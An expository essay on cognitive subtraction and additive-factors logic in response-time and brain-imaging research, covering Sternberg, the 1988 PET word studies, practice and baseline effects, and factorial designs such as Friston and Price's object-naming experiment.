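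Henson argues that researchers cannot determine the number of modules from interactions either, because they seldom know how a measure relates to the underlying process. He assumes only that the relation is monotonic, meaning that the measure always rises, or always falls, as the output of the process increases. Readings of 100, 200, 200 and 400, for example, have an interaction of 100 that disappears on a logarithmic scale, as the interaction did for 10, 20, 20 and 40. If the last reading were 300, the factors would be additive on the original scale but interact on the logarithmic one. Both scales put the readings in the same order, so assuming only a monotonic relation gives no reason to prefer either.

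If a factor raises the measure at one level of a second factor and lowers it at the other level, no monotonic transformation of the measure can make their effects additive. Even this kind of interaction does not convince Henson that there are two modules, because the output of a single module could rise with difficulty up to a point and then fall.

Sternberg had already partly answered the problem of scale in 2001. Additivity on a given scale is evidence for modules only if a plausible mechanism would make their contributions add up on that scale. Successive stages meet this condition for response time, because the total time is the sum of the stage times. He knew of no mechanism that would make contributions to the square root of a response time add up, so additivity on that scale would be weak evidence for modules. For some other measures, the logarithm is the right scale. If two independent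 detectors miss a faint signal with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, both miss it with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the logarithms of the probabilities add up. Researchers who study transformers have to make a similar choice between logits and probabilities.

This is a good reason to analyse response times in milliseconds, but it does not rule out Henson's single module, whose effects are also additive in milliseconds. However, his example requires the module's output to increase linearly with difficulty, and he argues in the same paper that modules should perform nonlinear operations, since a single linear operation could replace a chain of linear ones. He therefore shows that one module can produce additive effects, but not that it is likely to.

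### Evidence short of proof

In *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects* (2013), Sternberg writes that additivity increases belief in the joint hypothesis that the processes are successive and that the factors influence them selectively. He does not claim that it proves the existence of stages. How much additivity should increase that belief depends on how often the alternatives would also produce it. If additivity has a probability of 0.9 under the joint hypothesis and 0.3 under its rivals, finding it triples the odds in favour of the joint hypothesis. An interaction lowers the odds, but it doesn't show whether the assumption of stages, the assumption of selective influence or both are wrong.

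Sternberg was replying to Stafford and Gurney, who had studied the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word that may spell the name of another colour. The colour's saturation and whether it matched the word had additive effects. Stafford and Gurney claimed that a simulation with only one process could produce the same pattern. Sternberg checked their numbers and found that, at five levels of saturation, a conflicting word slowed the simulated response by 1.77, 1.10, 1.00, 1.12 and 1.47 in arbitrary units, compared with a neutral word. If the effects were additive, the five values would be equal.

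Other rival models do produce additive means. In a cascade model, a process passes on partial results before it finishes, so successive processes overlap in time. In an alternate-pathways model, a person uses one of two processes on each trial, and each factor slows only one of them. Sternberg observes that in all these models, additivity still follows from separate processes and selective influence. The models therefore weaken the case that the processes run one after another, but not the case that they are separate.

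In 1993, Roberts and Sternberg tried to distinguish such models by looking beyond the mean response times. If the durations of successive stages are statistically independent, the factors should also have additive effects on the variance. In addition, the sum of a random time from the condition with both factors easy and one from the condition with both hard should have the same distribution as the sum of random times from the two mixed conditions, because each sum contains one easy and one hard version of each stage. These tests are stricter than additivity of the means, and Roberts and Sternberg were able to use them to discriminate between the models in five sets of data.

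Henson's remedy is to take more than one measure. Suppose three levels of a factor produce readings of 10, 20 and 30 in one brain region and 10, 20 and 15 in another. A single module cannot explain this if both readings are monotonic functions of its output, because one reading rises from the second level to the third while the other falls. Henson warns that the two modules still need not be in the regions measured, because earlier processes may send the regions different inputs.

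He and Sternberg agree that it is informative when two factors selectively affect two measures. Sternberg describes an experiment by Smulders and colleagues (1995) that shows what the second measure can add. Fourteen people saw a digit that indicated which hand to use, and responded with one keystroke or three. Degrading the digit added 34 ms to the response time and the longer sequence added 25 ms. The interaction was only 2 ms, but its standard error was 5 ms, so a true interaction of 10 ms would still be compatible with the data. The researchers also recorded the lateralised readiness potential, whose onset divides each response time into two parts. Degrading the digit lengthened the part before the onset by 34 ms and the part after it by 1 ms. The longer sequence lengthened these parts by 4 ms and 21 ms respectively.

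The same kind of recording can reveal separate processes that are not stages. Osman and colleagues (1992) had people choose a hand according to the position of a character, but respond only if the character belonged to the right category, letter or digit. Having to use the hand opposite the character delayed the start of movement preparation by 121 ms, but delayed the point at which recordings from trials with and without a response diverged by only 3 ms. Making letters and digits look more alike delayed this divergence by 43 ms and the start of preparation by about 2 ms. Each factor affected mainly one process, but people began preparing a hand before they had worked out whether to respond.

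## The first PET maps of word processing

A response time combines everything a person does between the stimulus and the answer into one number. A PET scan gives a separate reading for each small volume of the brain, so subtracting one scan from another produces a map of differences. In 1988 Steven Petersen, Peter Fox, Michael Posner, Mark Mintun and Marcus Raichle used such maps to apply Donders's method to single words. A companion paper by members of the group, *Localization of cognitive operations in the human brain* (1988), set out the premise that the kinds of mental operations posited by cognitive theories happen in particular parts of the brain, and that a task such as reading combines these local computations.

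Seventeen people took part. Nouns appeared one at a time on a screen or, in other scans, came through earphones, while the scanner measured blood flow for about 40 seconds. There were four conditions:

- In the fixation condition, participants looked at a small mark on the screen.
- In the passive condition, they kept looking at the mark while nouns appeared or sounded, and did nothing about them.
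- In the repetition condition, they said each noun aloud.
- In the generation condition, they said a use for each noun, such as "eat" for "cake".

Each condition served as the baseline for the next one, so the four formed a ladder with three subtractions.

| Subtraction | What it was meant to isolate | Main regions |
|---|---|---|
| Passive words − fixation | Taking in a word and recognising its form | Visual cortex for seen words; auditory and left temporoparietal cortex for heard words |
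| Repetition − passive words | Planning and producing speech | Motor and premotor cortex, parts of the cerebellum |
| Generation − repetition | Associating by meaning and selecting a response | Left inferior frontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, right side of the cerebellum |

The left inferior frontal region lies low on the side of the frontal lobe, and the anterior cingulate lies on the inner surface between the two hemispheres. The researchers averaged the images across people because the changes in one person's blood flow are small compared with the noise. In a second task about meaning, participants watched silently for the names of dangerous animals. The left frontal region was active again, although nobody had to produce a verb. The researchers therefore associated this region with meaning, and the anterior cingulate with attention and the selection of a response.

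Petersen's group also used the maps to challenge a traditional account of reading, based on patients with brain damage, in which a reader converts a written word into its sound before saying or understanding it. Written words did not activate the left temporoparietal region that spoken words activated, so the group argued for parallel routes from vision to speech and meaning. This inference depends on the region's absence from a map, but a subtraction can miss a region that is equally active in both conditions. For example, people may talk to themselves silently while staring at a fixation mark, which could activate the region in the control condition too.

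### What else changes at each step

Each step of the ladder changes more than the table shows. Words that keep appearing attract attention in a way a fixed mark does not. Someone who has to repeat every word must attend to each one, and also hears their own voice. Someone who has to name a use must hold back the noun, search for a verb, choose among the candidates and perhaps check the choice, which takes effort and time.

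The lower steps of the ladder may already include processes that only later steps were supposed to add. Gabrieli, Poldrack and Desmond, in *The role of left prefrontal cortex in language and memory*, review a PET study in which people simply looked at words, pronounceable nonwords, unpronounceable letter strings or strings of invented letters. Only the words raised left prefrontal activity above its level during fixation, and they did so in almost the same place as verb generation. In another study, people searched for letters with a tall stroke, such as *b* or *d*, and had no reason to think about meaning. The same region was still more active for real words than for consonant strings or invented letters. If people process the meaning of any word they see, the repetition baseline includes some of this processing too. Subtracting repetition from generation would then show where generation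 requires more of it, but would miss the processing that the two tasks share.

Time on task is an obvious rival explanation for the last subtraction. The left frontal region might be more active whenever people work on a word for longer, and Gabrieli and colleagues point out that generating a verb takes substantially longer than reading a noun. The same problem affected two later studies that seemed to confirm the region's role in meaning. People took longer to judge whether a word was abstract or concrete than whether it was in capitals, and longer to judge whether it named a living thing than whether it contained a particular letter.

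An fMRI study tested this by adding a task that had little to do with meaning but took even longer than the abstract-or-concrete judgement. Participants decided whether a word's first letter comes before its last letter in the alphabet, as in "car", or after it, as in "table". Left prefrontal cortex was more active during the judgement about meaning than during this slower task, and the map was almost identical to the one from the comparison with the easy task about capitals. In another study, people judged whether two words were related in meaning or whether rows of asterisks had the same colour. The two tasks took equally long, and left prefrontal cortex was again more active during the judgement about meaning.

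These controls make it hard to attribute the left prefrontal result to difficulty in general, but they don't show which part of dealing with meaning matters. Gabrieli and colleagues also had people complete three-letter stems with the first word that came to mind. Left prefrontal activity was greater for stems with many possible completions, such as "sta", than for stems with few, such as "psa", which suggests that choosing among answers contributes to the activation. Conditions that activate this region also tend to improve people's later memory for the words, so the same contrast includes a difference in how well people store them.

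We also learn little from the controls about the other two regions in the last row of the table. Petersen, Fox and colleagues were cautious about the whole group of areas. Their longer 1989 report, *Positron emission tomographic studies of the processing of single words*, attributes them to tasks "making semantic or attentional demands".

### Less than 15 minutes of practice

If generation were a fixed component added to repetition, it should appear in the subtraction whenever people perform the generation task. In *Practice-related changes in human brain functional anatomy during nonmotor learning*, Raichle, Fiez and colleagues (1994) scanned people who were new to the task, then again after they had practised on the same list of nouns for less than 15 minutes. As before, the baseline task was saying the nouns aloud.

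Before practice, the task activated the anterior cingulate, left prefrontal and left posterior temporal cortex, and the right side of the cerebellum. All these areas were significantly less active after practice. Activity increased with practice in the left medial extrastriate cortex, a visual area, and on both sides in the Sylvian-insular cortex, in and around the deep groove above the temporal lobe. Raichle and colleagues describe the cortical circuitry after practice as "indistinguishable from simple word repetition". When they introduced a new list of nouns, the effects of practice reversed.

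People were still answering nouns with verbs, as instructed, but the subtraction meant to isolate verb generation now left almost no difference in cortical activity. The simplest explanation is that they had learned which verb to say for each noun. They no longer had to search for "eat" when they saw "cake", and could say it almost as automatically as they could read "cake" aloud. The effect of the new list supports this, because new words would not have removed tiredness or familiarity with the scanner.

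The areas that became more active with practice provide a more direct argument against pure insertion. Sylvian-insular cortex was more active in practised than in unpractised verb generation. Since practised generation looked like repetition, this area must also have been more active in repetition than in unpractised generation. So people generating verbs for the first time rely less on one circuit and more on another, rather than doing everything repetition requires plus something extra. A map that shows only increases over the baseline would not show the reduced activity.

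Schumacher, Hendricks and D'Esposito (2005) contrast theories in which practice changes the processes with theories in which it makes the same processes more efficient. Greater efficiency could explain part of the result, because a PET image adds up activity over the whole scan. A region that is just as active for each word, but for half as long, will give a smaller reading. Gabrieli and colleagues add that learning in one region could shorten the work of an entire network and so reduce activity in regions where nothing has been learned. But shorter processing would not by itself make other regions more active, so the replacement of one circuit by another better explains the whole pattern.

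Left prefrontal activity fell when people repeated a judgement about the meaning of words, but it did not change when they saw words for a second time and judged only whether the words were in capitals. Familiarity alone therefore cannot explain the fall either.

The shift also occurs outside language. *The effects of practice on the functional anatomy of task performance*, a 1998 review, reports similar changes in people who practised tracing a maze. It interprets the regions active at first as a scaffold that supports unskilled performance until the brain has stored what it needs elsewhere. On this account, left frontal cortex contributes to generating verbs at a particular stage of learning. "Generation" then names the task people are given, and the process that the subtraction isolates depends on how often they have done that task with the same words.

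### Rest as the lowest baseline

The ladder began with fixation, which leaves people free to think about anything. Researchers often chose such a condition because it seemed close to doing nothing. But when they subtracted fixation or eyes-closed rest from many different tasks, they kept finding regions that were less active during the tasks. *Searching for a baseline* (2001) calls these decreases "mysterious" and considers whether the resting brain performs its own mental operations. Rest is still a common baseline in clinical scanning, and Voets and colleagues note that many commercial protocols alternate between task and rest.

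In 2001 Craig Stark and Larry Squire tested how the choice of baseline affects memory research. They scanned people with fMRI while they looked at new and familiar pictures, and compared the results with rest and several undemanding tasks, such as deciding whether a digit was odd or even. The medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus and is essential for forming new memories, was substantially more active during rest than during several of the other baselines. Using rest as the baseline could therefore shrink the apparent response to the pictures, remove it or turn it into a decrease.

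Some invented readings show how this happens. Suppose activity is 103 units during rest and 100 during the digit task.

| | Activity | Minus rest | Minus digit task |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New pictures** | 103 | 0 | +3 |
| **Familiar pictures** | 101 | −2 | +1 |

With rest as the baseline, the region seems not to respond to new pictures and to become less active for familiar ones. With the digit task as the baseline, it seems to respond to both. The difference between new and familiar pictures is 2 units in either case, because the baseline cancels, so researchers can test whether novelty matters by comparing the two kinds of picture directly. Whether looking at pictures engages the region at all still depends on what counts as zero.

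The digit task is also an imperfect baseline. It might lower activity in the region, in which case subtracting it would exaggerate the effect of the pictures. Kubit and Jack (2013), in *Rethinking the role of the rTPJ in attention and social cognition*, argue that a similar problem has misled researchers about attention and the right temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. In a common experiment, a cue usually indicates where a target will appear, but on some trials it is wrong and participants have to move their attention elsewhere. Activity near the junction is higher on these invalid trials, and according to an influential theory, the region acts as a circuit breaker that interrupts attention so that it can move.

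Kubit and Jack suggest that the back part of this area belongs to a network for thinking about other people, and that concentrating on a task with no social content suppresses it. Suppose activity is 100 units at rest, 94 when the cue is valid and 98 when it is invalid. Subtracting valid from invalid gives an increase of 4, although activity is below its resting level in both conditions. On their account, the increase can occur because the invalid cue breaks the participant's concentration and briefly lifts the suppression, even if the region does nothing to redirect attention.

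To test this idea against published results, Kubit and Jack pooled the peak locations from 14 papers on redirecting attention (139 locations), 12 on detecting rare targets (199 locations) and 12 on reasoning about other people's beliefs and intentions (104 locations). After a reviewer questioned the selection, they added 4 papers on redirecting attention and 16 on reasoning about others, and the results were very similar. The centre for redirecting attention lay between the other two, about 9 mm from the one for reasoning about others and 10 mm from the one for detecting targets. In resting scans from 396 people, the centres for reasoning about others and for detecting targets had opposite patterns of correlation with the rest of the brain, and the pattern for the centre between them looked like a mixture of the two.

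We would expect this if the attention result combined real activation in one region with released suppression in its neighbour. But the method blurred each location over about 10 mm, roughly the distance between neighbouring centres, so a small third region with its own function could be difficult to distinguish from a mixture. The analysis of resting scans also removed the average signal of the brain's grey matter, which can itself create negative correlations. Kubit and Jack reply that tasks raise and lower activity in the same regions relative to rest, a pattern that does not depend on that step. Comparing invalid trials with rest as well as with valid trials would best separate the two explanations, because activity well above rest would be hard to explain as suppression lifting. Kubit and Jack themselves call the hypothesis tentative.

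Even so, their general warning applies to any subtraction. In a news article from Case Western Reserve University, Jack calls the effect "cognitive addition", because some parts of the brain do more when a task demands less. The article uses the 1988 cake-and-eat experiment to explain how subtraction works, but the warning probably doesn't undermine that experiment's result for left frontal cortex. That region was more active when people looked at words than at a fixation mark, so there is no sign that reading suppresses it.

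Jack is less convincing about mind wandering. In 2007, Malia Mason and colleagues had linked it to a large network now called the default mode network. Jack says we can rule this out, because social tasks raise activity in the network above its resting level and surely involve less mind wandering than rest does. This shows that mind wandering can't be the network's only function, but the network could still play a part in it, particularly since people's thoughts often drift to other people.

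### Van Orden and Paap against subtraction, and Roskies's reply

In 1997 the psychologists Guy Van Orden and Kenneth Paap argued, using PET as their example, that subtraction is circular, and that results like these reflected this problem rather than fixable flaws in particular experiments. To choose a baseline, a researcher must already have a true theory of each task's components. Petersen's group chose repetition as the baseline for generation because they supposed that generation consists of repetition plus association and selection. If that is wrong, the scanner still produces a map with bright regions, which the researcher may take as evidence for the assumed components.

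Van Orden and Paap also argued that the components must be modules in a strictly feed-forward system, in which each one passes its results to the next and receives nothing back. Otherwise, adding a later component could change an earlier one. They doubted that either condition holds, and concluded that attempts to divide cognition this way had failed to produce general and reliable accounts.

The philosopher Adina Roskies replied in 2010. She rejected the conclusions that subtractive imaging is fundamentally flawed, unfalsifiable and unable to bear on the nature of the mind, but she accepted that some of the criticisms were justified and drew attention to real scientific problems. She offered what she considered a more realistic picture of imaging research and identified three assumptions that she thought it does depend on. These are fewer than, or different from, the assumptions its critics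 attribute to it.

She is right about falsifiability, at least for a series of experiments rather than a single map. If left frontal activity reflects meaning, it should have remained when the control task was harder, and that prediction could have failed. If generation is a fixed process, its regions should have stayed active with practice, and they did not. *Severe tests in neuroimaging* (2014) defends imaging in a similar way, using the philosopher Deborah Mayo's view that data support a hypothesis only if it has passed a test that it would probably have failed if it were false. The comparison with the slow alphabet task is a stronger test of a theory about meaning than generation minus repetition, which is weak because almost any difference in effort would also have produced bright regions.

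So researchers do not need a true theory in advance. They can start with a provisional one, as Petersen's group did, and correct it through later experiments. The right side of the cerebellum was a surprise in 1988, which suggests that the method can reveal more than researchers had assumed. But scientists do not always run the later experiments. Shulman and Rothman cite a survey of fMRI studies from 2007 to 2011 in which only 11 per cent tested cognitive theories. In the others, researchers assumed that the processes existed and used imaging to locate them. Van Orden and Paap's complaint about circularity is fair for those studies.

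Their demand for a strictly feed-forward system is too strong. Suppose activity in a visual region equals 10 units of input from the eyes plus half the activity of a frontal region. If generating a verb raises frontal activity from 0 to 4, visual activity rises from 10 to 12, and the subtraction shows both regions. If a brighter word provides 20 units of input, the rise is still 2. Feedback therefore does not have to make effects interact, and the map correctly identifies the regions whose activity depends on the task. But it would be wrong to conclude that the visual region helps to associate cakes with eating. A 40-second scan cannot show which region changed first, and a factorial experiment that varied the brightness would not reveal the error, because it would find no interaction.

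The practice study is a good example of an imaging result that bears on the nature of the mind. Response times had long shown that people become faster with practice, but a faster response could come from the same process or a different one. The scans provide evidence for a different process, including a decrease that the original theory of the task did not predict. The result also supports Van Orden and Paap's doubts about the ladder, because the repetition task turned out to use a circuit that people rely on less when they first generate verbs. Roskies's reply does not make repetition a better baseline for that comparison.

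## Object naming in the PET scanner

Raichle's group exposed a failure of pure insertion by scanning people doing the same task before and after practice. A factorial design can test for such a failure directly. In *The trouble with cognitive subtraction*, Karl Friston, Cathy Price and four colleagues treat pure insertion as the claim that the cognitive components of a task do not interact, which an experiment can refute. They mainly argue that this claim is false of the brain. A psychologist may describe naming an object as recognising it and then retrieving its name, but the neurons that recognise the object may work differently when the person needs to name it.

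They also proposed that a complete description of a brain region would include both main effects and interactions. In a factorial experiment, the main effect of a component is the average difference it makes across the levels of the other factor. Friston's group used it to measure what a component does independently of the others, and used the interaction to measure how two components combine. Two years later, in *Imaging neuroscience*, Friston observed that brain imaging had so far dealt largely with activations.

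### Four conditions and four subtractions

Friston and Price (2001), in *Dynamic representations and generative models of brain function*, describe the group's own experiment. Participants saw either a coloured object or a coloured shape that did not depict anything. They answered either with the word "yes" or with a name:

| | Answer "yes" | Answer with a name |
|---|---|---|
| **Shape** | "yes" | the colour of the shape |
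| **Object** | "yes" | the name of the object |

The rows differ in object recognition and the columns in phonological retrieval, or finding the sound of a word. Because participants speak in all four conditions, the effects of speech movements should largely cancel out. Six people had 12 PET scans each, enough for three scans of each condition.

The interesting result was in the left inferotemporal cortex, on the lower part of the temporal lobe. When participants had to produce a name, blood flow there was higher for objects than for shapes. When they only said "yes", it was not. Retrieving the name of a colour did not activate the region either. These invented readings reproduce the pattern:

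| | Answer "yes" | Answer with a name | What naming adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shape** | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| **Object** | 60 | 64 | 4 |
| **What the object adds** | 0 | 4 | |

A researcher who had run only two of the conditions could have reached any of these conclusions:

| Subtraction | Result | Natural conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Object "yes" − shape "yes" | 0 | The region plays no part in recognising objects |
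| Object name − shape colour | 4 | The region helps to recognise objects |
| Shape colour − shape "yes" | 0 | The region plays no part in retrieving names |
| Object name − object "yes" | 4 | The region helps to retrieve names |

All four subtractions look well matched, yet the first conclusion contradicts the second and the third contradicts the fourth.

Adding more steps does not help. Phillips's *Experimental Design*, a set of lecture slides on imaging statistics, arranges three of these conditions in a sequence like the one Petersen's group used. Participants say "yes" to a shape, then say "yes" to an object, then name the object. With the readings above, subtracting each step from the next gives 4 units for name retrieval and none for object recognition. If the middle step is changed to naming the shape's colour, the same method gives 4 units for object recognition and none for name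 retrieval.

The main effects are not very informative here either. Recognising an object adds (0 + 4)/2 = 2 units on average, and so does retrieving a name, but neither adds 2 units in any condition people performed. *Testing for interactions in multivariate data* gives a more extreme example, a drug with opposite effects on young and old people. Its main effect can be zero although it strongly affects both groups. The 1996 proposal to measure a component by its main effect therefore works well only when the interaction is small.

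### Six people and a lenient threshold

The map that Friston and Price published in 2001 shows every point where the interaction reached *p* < 0.05, without correcting for the number of points tested. If a map had 10,000 independent points and no real effects, about 500 of them would pass that threshold by chance. The *p*-value at the peak may have been far below 0.05, and inferotemporal cortex is an obvious place to look in an experiment on recognising objects. But the experiment had only six participants. In 1998 Friston still listed statistical models that support conclusions about a wider population as a future development, so the original analysis probably established the interaction only for the six people scanned.

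An interaction is also harder to measure than a main effect. With 72 equally noisy scans, each main effect compares one half of the scans with the other half, which is as precise as using all 72 for a single subtraction. The interaction compares four averages of 18 scans each, so its standard error is twice as large. A small factorial experiment can easily miss an interaction, so researchers shouldn't take a non-significant one as support for pure insertion.

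Changing the measurement scale would not remove the interaction in the invented readings, because the object has no effect in one column and a positive effect in the other. But a single module that responds only to overall difficulty, like the one Henson described, could produce this pattern if it had a threshold that only object naming exceeded.

### Name retrieval or a closer look

Friston, Price and their colleagues concluded from the interaction in 1996 that the region is involved in phonological retrieval during object naming, even though retrieval alone does not activate it. The data do not establish this, because an interaction alone does not show which of the two processes changed.

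Price herself later helped develop a rival explanation. In *From objects to names*, Humphreys, Price and Riddoch (1999) argue that naming an object involves more visual processing than recognising it. A person can say "yes" to a picture of a spaniel after barely looking at it, but to name it they must distinguish it from similar animals. Their evidence includes patients with subtle perceptual problems who have trouble naming objects but can still access what they know about them. Humphreys, Riddoch and Price had earlier concluded, in *Top-down processes in object identification*, that later stages of identification activate earlier visual stages. Recognition would then continue after name retrieval begins. On this account, the inferotemporal region might be doing extra visual processing while other regions find the word.

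Attention could have a similar effect. In an fMRI experiment that Friston describes, people watched moving dots and, on alternate presentations, tried to detect changes in their speed, although the speed never changed. Activity in V5, an area that responds to visual motion, depended on activity in earlier visual areas, and a given rise in those areas went with a larger rise in V5 when people were trying to detect a change. V5 responds to motion in both conditions and attention strengthens that response, so the difference doesn't show that V5 produces attention. Having to name an object could strengthen the response of inferotemporal cortex in the same way.

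### Disturbing the region

Scans cannot show whether people need a region to name objects. Stewart, Meyer and colleagues (2001), in *Left posterior BA37 is involved in object recognition*, investigated this with magnetic pulses that briefly disturb the underlying cortex. They stimulated left BA37, an area towards the back of the lower temporal lobe, at ten pulses per second for 600 ms. As a control, they stimulated a site near the top of the head.

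| Task | People tested | Average time with control stimulation (ms) | People significantly slower with stimulation over left BA37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming pictures | 5 | 707 | 5 |
| Naming colours | 6 | 639 | 0 |
| Reading words | 5 | 431 | 1 |
| Reading nonwords | 6 | 763 | 0 |

Stimulation delayed picture naming by an average of 119 ms. Stewart and colleagues attribute the delay to object recognition, because stimulation generally didn't affect reading, which also requires phonological processing. The nonwords are also evidence against a general effect of difficulty, since reading them took even longer than naming pictures.

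The result fits the visual-processing explanation better than the idea that the region retrieves words of every kind. But every task required people to say a specific word or nonword. Because people never had to recognise objects without naming them, the experiment cannot show whether the disturbed region matters for recognition in general or only when people need a name. We also can't be sure that the pulses reached the place where Friston's group found the interaction. Stewart and colleagues cite an imaging study by Moore and Price that divides BA37 into three parts, with object recognition at the back, phonological retrieval 2 cm further forward, and meaning at the front.

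The claim from the interaction experiment that retrieval alone leaves the region inactive applies at most to one small area of the lower temporal lobe, because a neighbouring part does respond when people retrieve a name without an object. *The neural regions sustaining object recognition and naming* (1996) reports a PET study by some of the same researchers in which people viewed objects, named objects, viewed shapes or named the shapes' colours. Both kinds of naming activated the left posterior basal temporal lobe, on the underside of the brain. Price and Friston found the same activation when people named words or letters.

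### How pure the four conditions are

Phillips warns that people may silently name an object while they say "yes" to it. Subtracting that condition from object naming would then remove some of the name retrieval that the researcher wants to see. However, silent naming can't explain the interaction, because it would make the region more active when people said "yes" to objects, and so make the interaction smaller.

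Colour naming is a more serious problem. The subtraction depends on "name retrieval" being the same process in both rows, but colours come from a short list, while nearly every picture requires a different word. Stewart and colleagues, for instance, used seven colours and 180 pictures, with 180 trials of each task. Someone who says "red" for the twentieth time may hardly have to search for the word. As in the verb experiment, such practice can change which regions people rely on. The inferotemporal region might therefore respond to any difficult retrieval, with or without an object to recognise, and colour naming might be too easy to activate it.

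The two naming tasks also direct attention to different features, since people must look at an object's shape to name it but can ignore shape when naming a colour. The objects were coloured too, so the experiment could have included a condition in which people named an object's colour. If the region became active in that condition, retrieving any name would be enough to strengthen its response to objects. If it remained inactive, the effect would depend on naming the object itself.

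### What Friston and Price thought later

In their 2001 paper, Friston and Price took the result as evidence that the region is specialised for object recognition in the context of naming, and no longer focused on phonological retrieval. They distinguished latent from contextual specialisation. Latent specialisation depends only on connections that drive a region's response, and is the same in every context. Contextual specialisation depends on connections that modify the response, mostly from regions higher in the hierarchy. In their theory, higher regions continually predict the input to lower ones, and the lower regions respond to the error in the prediction, so what a region responds to depends on activity in the rest of the brain.

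Friston and Price acknowledge that the naming experiment does not show where the modifying influence comes from, though they suggest temporal or parietal regions. For evidence about a source, they turn to an experiment with degraded pictures of faces and other objects, which participants had seen beforehand in some scans but not in others. A region in the right inferotemporal cortex responded more to faces than to objects only when activity in a parietal region was high. They infer that the parietal region modified the response. But parietal activity varied because the experimenters had varied what people saw beforehand, and seeing the pictures could have affected each region separately.

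A recording study in monkeys by Sugase and colleagues, which they also cite, is better evidence than the naming experiment that what a neuron represents can change. The first part of a temporal neuron's response distinguished monkey faces, human faces and shapes. Information about identity or expression appeared about 50 ms later on average. The later firing conveyed different information, whereas the naming experiment found only more blood flow in one condition. A region that always compares what a person sees with stored shapes would also show more blood flow when naming required more comparisons, even if its function stayed the same.

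In *Modules and brain mapping* (2011), Friston and Price look back at the early PET subtractions. They write that "our first misconception" was to think that one could associate the resulting activation with the added process. They still hold that the brain has modules, but argue that a module need not respond to the same input in the same way every time.

The examples in the 2011 review also address some of the earlier experiment's weaknesses. In one design, people see either pictures or written names, and either name them or categorise them by meaning. Categorising requires people to recognise the picture, so it is a more demanding control than saying "yes". Another example, from unpublished data, describes a person with damage to the left putamen, a structure deep in the brain. Activity in their left precentral cortex, which helps control speech, was abnormally low when they read successfully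 but normal when they named objects. This suggests that the precentral region depends on the putamen for reading but not for naming. The 1996 experiment had no such evidence about the source of its interaction.

### Both designs in current use

By 2011 Friston and Price considered factorial designs the mainstay of brain imaging, and said that their own unit had not used a design with fewer than two factors for nearly a decade. They searched PubMed for papers on the brain that mentioned fMRI or PET, and found 1,854 with the word "interaction" and 1,615 with "subtraction". These counts are a poor guide to how common the designs were, because "interaction" also appears in papers about drug or social interactions, and many researchers who subtract one condition from another call it a contrast.

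Recent experiments include both kinds. *The Stroop effect involves an excitatory–inhibitory fronto-cerebellar loop* crosses stimulus type (with or without words) with response type (spoken or manual). *Reduced finger tapping speed in patients with schizophrenia and psychomotor slowing* crosses three groups of people with two levels of task complexity and two ways of starting the movement, and reports an interaction between each pair of factors. The 2025 guide by Jones and colleagues still introduces the comparison of two conditions as the classic design and a useful starting point, with interaction designs as one alternative.

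Simple contrasts also persist because researchers pool them. *Consistent activation differences versus differences in consistent activation* compares ways of combining published results, using contrasts such as "2-back > 0-back". In a 2-back task, people decide whether each item matches the one two places earlier. In a 0-back task, they only look for a fixed target. Pooling makes the estimate of the difference between tasks more precise but does not remove any interaction from that difference.

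Language tasks and their controls are often not matched even on basic demands. *Neuroplasticity in Post-Stroke Aphasia*, a review of imaging research on people who lost language abilities after a stroke, examined 129 contrasts in 86 studies. About two thirds of the contrasts matched the language task and its control on visual demands, but only about one third matched them on cognitive demands.

Subtraction can also remove what a researcher wants to measure. *Task-General Efficiency of Evidence Accumulation as a Computationally Defined Neurocognitive Trait* criticises the common practice of subtracting brain activity in trials that require a response from activity in trials that require people to withhold one. The researchers fitted a diffusion model to people's behaviour and found that how efficiently someone accumulated evidence in one kind of trial correlated at 0.73 with their efficiency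 in the other. If people differ mainly in this shared ability, the subtraction removes most of the differences between people.

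## Word judgements with three ways of answering

In the object-naming experiment, the researchers were interested in both factors, but most tasks also include giving an answer, a process nobody wants to study. Researchers usually ask for the same kind of response in a task and its control, and expect it to cancel out when they subtract. In *Cognitive subtractions may not add up* (1997), Jennings, McIntosh, Kapur, Tulving and Houle tested whether the response cancels out.

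Six men and six women had six PET scans each. During each scan they saw 48 concrete nouns, one every two and a half seconds. In three scans they judged whether each word named something living, and in the other three whether it contained the letter "a". For each task, they answered once by clicking a mouse, once by speaking aloud and once by silently thinking "yes" or "no".

The researchers had designed the two tasks to differ only in the use of word meaning. If the response simply adds its own activity to the rest, the activity in any region is

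Y(task, response) = constant + T(task) + R(response).

Subtracting the letter task from the meaning task then removes the response:

Y(meaning, response) − Y(letter, response) = T(meaning) − T(letter).

All three subtractions should therefore produce the same map, but they did not. Jennings, McIntosh and Kapur (1998), in *Mapping Neural Interactivity onto Regional Activity*, report which regions were significantly more active in the meaning task:

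| Region | Clicking | Speaking | Silent thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left inferior frontal cortex | yes (largest increase) | yes (somewhat smaller) | yes (very small) |
| Anterior cingulate cortex, right cerebellum | yes | yes | no |
| Right middle frontal cortex | yes | no | yes |
| Left fusiform gyrus | no | yes | yes |
| Left superior frontal and superior temporal cortex | yes | no | no |
| Left medial frontal and posterior cingulate cortex | no | yes | no |
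| Right inferior parietal cortex, right lentiform nucleus | no | no | yes |

Left inferior frontal cortex, which Petersen's group had linked with meaning in 1988, was the main region shared by all three maps. Even there, the size of the increase depended on how people responded. A researcher who used only one way of answering would have had no reason to suspect that the rest of the map depended on that choice.

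The table probably exaggerates the differences, because a region can reach significance in one map and narrowly miss it in another. But the researchers also tested directly for an interaction between task and response, using partial least squares, which relates the experimental conditions to the whole brain image at once. The interaction was significant, so the overall pattern did change with the response, though some rows of the table might not hold up in a new experiment.

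### Accuracy and memory

After the last scan, participants took a recognition test to check whether they had taken the task less seriously when nobody could see their answers. People usually remember words better after thinking about their meaning than after checking their letters, and these participants did so to a similar extent whichever way they had answered. They should have recognised fewer words from the living-or-not task if they had neglected that judgement during silent thought, and more words from the letter task if they had thought about meaning while doing it silently.

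When participants answered by clicking, they got 94 per cent right in the meaning task and 99 per cent in the letter task. When they answered by speaking, they got 98 and 99 per cent. Jennings and colleagues found no significant interaction between task and way of answering in these scores, and concluded that differences in effort or attention did not produce the interaction in the scans.

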